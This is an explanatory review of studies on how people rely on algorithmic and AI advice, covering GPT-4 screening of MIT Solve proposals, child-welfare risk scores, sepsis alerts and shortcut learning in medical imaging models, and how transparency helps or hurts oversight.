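MIT Solve runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community screeners decide whether each of 48 real proposals from MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge was good enough for the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind any failure. The researchers randomly assigned every screener to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons.

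Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failure on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, adding written reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 points more often if it came with reasons. A screener can check a factual claim against the proposal, but she has only her own opinion to weigh against a claim that the idea lacks originality. The interviews support this reading. UMass Amherst's *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations* (2024), a seminar notice with an early abstract, reports that the reasons led screeners to doubt their own judgment.

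Experts and community screeners responded similarly, but "expert" meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether medical or engineering knowledge protects people from persuasive text.

The early drafts mainly reported how often screeners rejected proposals and followed GPT-4. By that measure the reasons looked successful, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the 2024 draft, calls them "particularly effective", though it also warns of uncritical acceptance. Because greater agreement is an improvement only if the advice is right, later versions compare the screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports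 that both kinds of AI support led to better decisions than unaided screening, but that adding reasons did not improve decisions further. In the newest version, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not.

The harm came from recommendations to reject. Screeners who saw the AI's reasons were especially likely to follow these, even when the panel would have let the proposal through. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly going against the AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's article about the paper, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions and 54% without AI. If overall agreement was that similar in the two AI conditions, the reasons mainly changed which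 recommendations people followed, and the overall rate alone would not have shown the effect.

At this stage of a competition, wrongly rejecting a proposal is hard to undo, but later judges can still turn down one that wrongly passed. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that written reasons might do better in quality control or fraud detection, where wrongly rejecting something is often the safer error, though they have not tested this.

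The panel's verdict is also an imperfect standard, because it is based on four people's opinions rather than on which projects later succeeded. Like GPT-4, the experts may have given a low rating to an unusual idea that would have worked. The conference version reports signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential, an error of the kind such a panel would tend to undercount.

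### The algorithm that staff could understand

Employees at a large multinational fashion company decide how many of each product to send to each store. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared how these employees used an algorithm they could understand and one they could not. Employees were more likely to accept advice from the opaque one. In a summary of the research, MIT Sloan attributes this to the opaque model being harder to question.

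The researchers found the reason in their interviews. Employees who could follow an algorithm's reasoning looked for what it had left out and adjusted the recommendation, often with too much confidence in their own diagnosis. Suppose the readable algorithm bases its advice on recent sales. An employee who remembers that it rained last week may add 20 coats to the order, although the rain hardly affected sales. Employees could not look for such gaps in the opaque algorithm's reasoning, and they accepted its recommendations largely because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

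At MIT Solve, reasons made people agree with the model more, while a readable model made the fashion employees agree less. GPT-4's text gave arguments for its recommendation, whereas anyone who reads a simple algorithm can see what it leaves out. For example, a doctor shown a five-line risk score can see at once that it ignores the patient's kidney disease. Whether her correction helps depends on how well she can estimate the effect of the disease, and the fashion employees' corrections apparently did more harm than good.

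The comparison has a weakness because the company used two algorithms that gave different recommendations, and employees may have noticed that one was better. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same recommendations and show only some of them the calculation, as the apartment-price experiment did.

Clearer information can also increase acceptance of a tool's advice. Managers at the clothing chain Zara often overrode a tool that recommended sale prices. IESE Insight reports that when Zara gave them feedback on their revenue that was easier to interpret, the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. This feedback showed the results of their own decisions rather than the tool's reasoning, so it resembles the feedback on right and wrong answers that lay participants rarely get.

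### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave workers at its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each reported case from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that authorities will later remove a child from the home, or that somebody will report the child again. Workers decide whether to open an investigation, but if the score for removal risk is 18 or higher, they must investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise.

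The county later discovered that the tool had displayed wrong scores because database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, including facts about a family's history with child welfare. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones, which allowed them to study errors that researchers could not ethically have created on purpose.

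| Score that workers saw | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| Flagged for mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
| Flagged by mistake | 57% |
| 11 to 15, and correct or too high | about 30% |
| 11 to 15, but too low | almost 60% |

The workers took the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have flagged. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall share of investigations stayed at about 45%. But they were much better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. When the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they still investigated cases that should have been flagged about as often as cases that were flagged. When scores were too high, a difference was visible only at the top of the scale, where workers investigated wrongly scored cases less often than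 correctly scored ones.

These figures do not prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who listened to an alarming call and read the family's file would often have investigated regardless of the score. Her decision would then match the corrected score better than the displayed one, even if she never suspected a fault. Whether workers noticed the errors matters little for children's safety, but it affects what designers should copy from the hotline. Its protection seems to have come from workers' access to independent information rather than from recognising bad scores.

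De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had all learned to make these decisions without a score. Staff hired later might rely on it more. The decisions seem to have been sensible by another standard too. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

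The tool displayed no explanation, so this deployment cannot show whether one would have helped. The researchers consider both possibilities. If the screen had listed "previous reports: 0", a worker who knew the family had three would have spotted the fault at once. Another worker might have trusted the list and never opened the file with the correct number.

### Sepsis alerts and what a log can record

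Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save a patient. TREWS, an alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, searches hospital records for early signs of sepsis and displays the measurements that contributed to an alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, analysed two years of logs from five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts. Patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than other patients with alerts.

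A related analysis by Adams and colleagues (2022) found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alerts a clinician had confirmed within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but did not randomly assign them to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may respond fastest when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances even without the alert.

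The logs show that clinicians did not simply obey the system. The logs alone cannot show whether clinicians relied on it appropriately, because a dismissed alert may have been a false alarm or a missed chance to treat. To measure how often clinicians followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, a hospital also needs each patient's eventual diagnosis. Even then, a correct alert will look false if early antibiotics prevent sepsis.

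For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians who used TREWS. Many had come to trust it through their own experience and the support of colleagues, without understanding how the model worked. Fashion employees had accepted their opaque algorithm for much the same reason. Such trust is reasonable if somebody has tested the system well, but people can keep trusting it after the patients or the software change.

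In a more recent study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) followed 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians received comments from a language model, with a red signal for serious concerns, and the software recorded whether the concern remained at the end of the visit. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found that clinicians who received the comments made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. OpenAI, whose model the system used, took part in the study.

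The work on TREWS and the Nairobi system did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so the records concern reliance on each system as a whole. A hospital could fairly easily isolate the effect of the explanations by hiding the list of contributing measurements for a random half of alerts, then comparing how often clinicians confirmed real sepsis and dismissed false alarms in each half.

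### Asthma and pneumonia

Developers also use transparency to look for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. The best-known case began in the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a separate program that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

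Doctors could explain the pattern: hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that relied on this pattern could lead hospitals to send asthma patients home. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, but they decided not to use the neural network because they had no way of knowing what similar patterns it had learned.

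Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the records of 14,199 patients and fitted an additive model. Asthma again appeared protective in the model, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The model was readable and still slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.846.

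The graph showed only that asthma lowered the prediction. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the cause. A statistician working alone might have reported this as a surprising medical discovery.

The researchers proposed removing the asthma term or letting experts change it. If the term subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds, a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% gets a prediction of 6.3%, and deleting the term restores the 10%. But 10% may be too low for an asthma patient treated at home, because the records contain few such patients. Experts could raise the number, but they would be guessing. A hospital might do better to exclude asthma patients from the model and always refer them to a doctor.

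### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Deep networks have no curves to read, and developers found their faults less directly. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could therefore do well by learning which hospital an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of 0.861.

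The researchers trained a network on X-rays from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. They then trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps highlighted one clue, the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to show left and right, which differ between hospitals. However, the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image, so covering the markers would not have solved the problem.

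*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar fault in networks meant to detect COVID-19. In many published data sets, images of infected patients came from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. A network's AUC fell from 0.995 on images from its own sources to about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. The researchers used heatmaps to find suspicious features, such as text markers and the position of the shoulders, then altered those features and confirmed that the predictions changed. The second step matters because a heatmap may highlight a mark that does not affect the network's prediction, as the watermark experiment showed.

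Zech and colleagues recommended testing a network on images from other hospitals before using it in practice. Developers can also collect images of sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals, so that the hospital's identity no longer predicts the disease. One of the researchers' experiments supports this second remedy. When they deliberately made pneumonia rates more unequal between the two training hospitals, results improved on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

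Auditors can find some shortcuts without heatmaps or other explanations of the network. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked how well a network detected collapsed lungs in patients with and without a chest drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, who still need treatment. A radiologist had to label the drains for this comparison.

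### Repairing a model and advising on a case

A developer looking for faults in a model has several advantages over a doctor receiving advice about one patient. She can compare thousands of cases, which makes a pattern such as "low risk whenever the patient has asthma" easier to notice. She can also alter an image and run the model again. If she investigates a harmless mark because of a misleading heatmap, she loses an afternoon, whereas a doctor misled by the same heatmap may reject a correct diagnosis.

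Correcting a fault in a model can protect patients even when their doctors would have missed it. Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 pneumonia patients, 500 of whom have asthma. A developer who corrects the asthma curve changes all 500 predictions before anyone sees them. If the hospital instead shows doctors the original curve and they recognise the fault in 60% of the cases, they will still accept misleadingly low scores for 200 patients. The 60% figure may be optimistic, since heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the advice of deliberately biased models.

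These cases are better evidence that transparency can reveal serious faults than that it usually does. The asthma error stood out because doctors know that asthma makes breathing problems worse. A curve that set the risk for 55-year-olds slightly too low would look normal. The known cases also leave out any faults that nobody noticed.

Developers can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used additive models and SHAP charts, including through a survey of 197 data scientists. Many trusted the charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An audit therefore needs people who understand both the method and the subject. It also needs tests that don't rely on someone noticing an odd graph, such as checking results from another hospital or from separate groups of patients.
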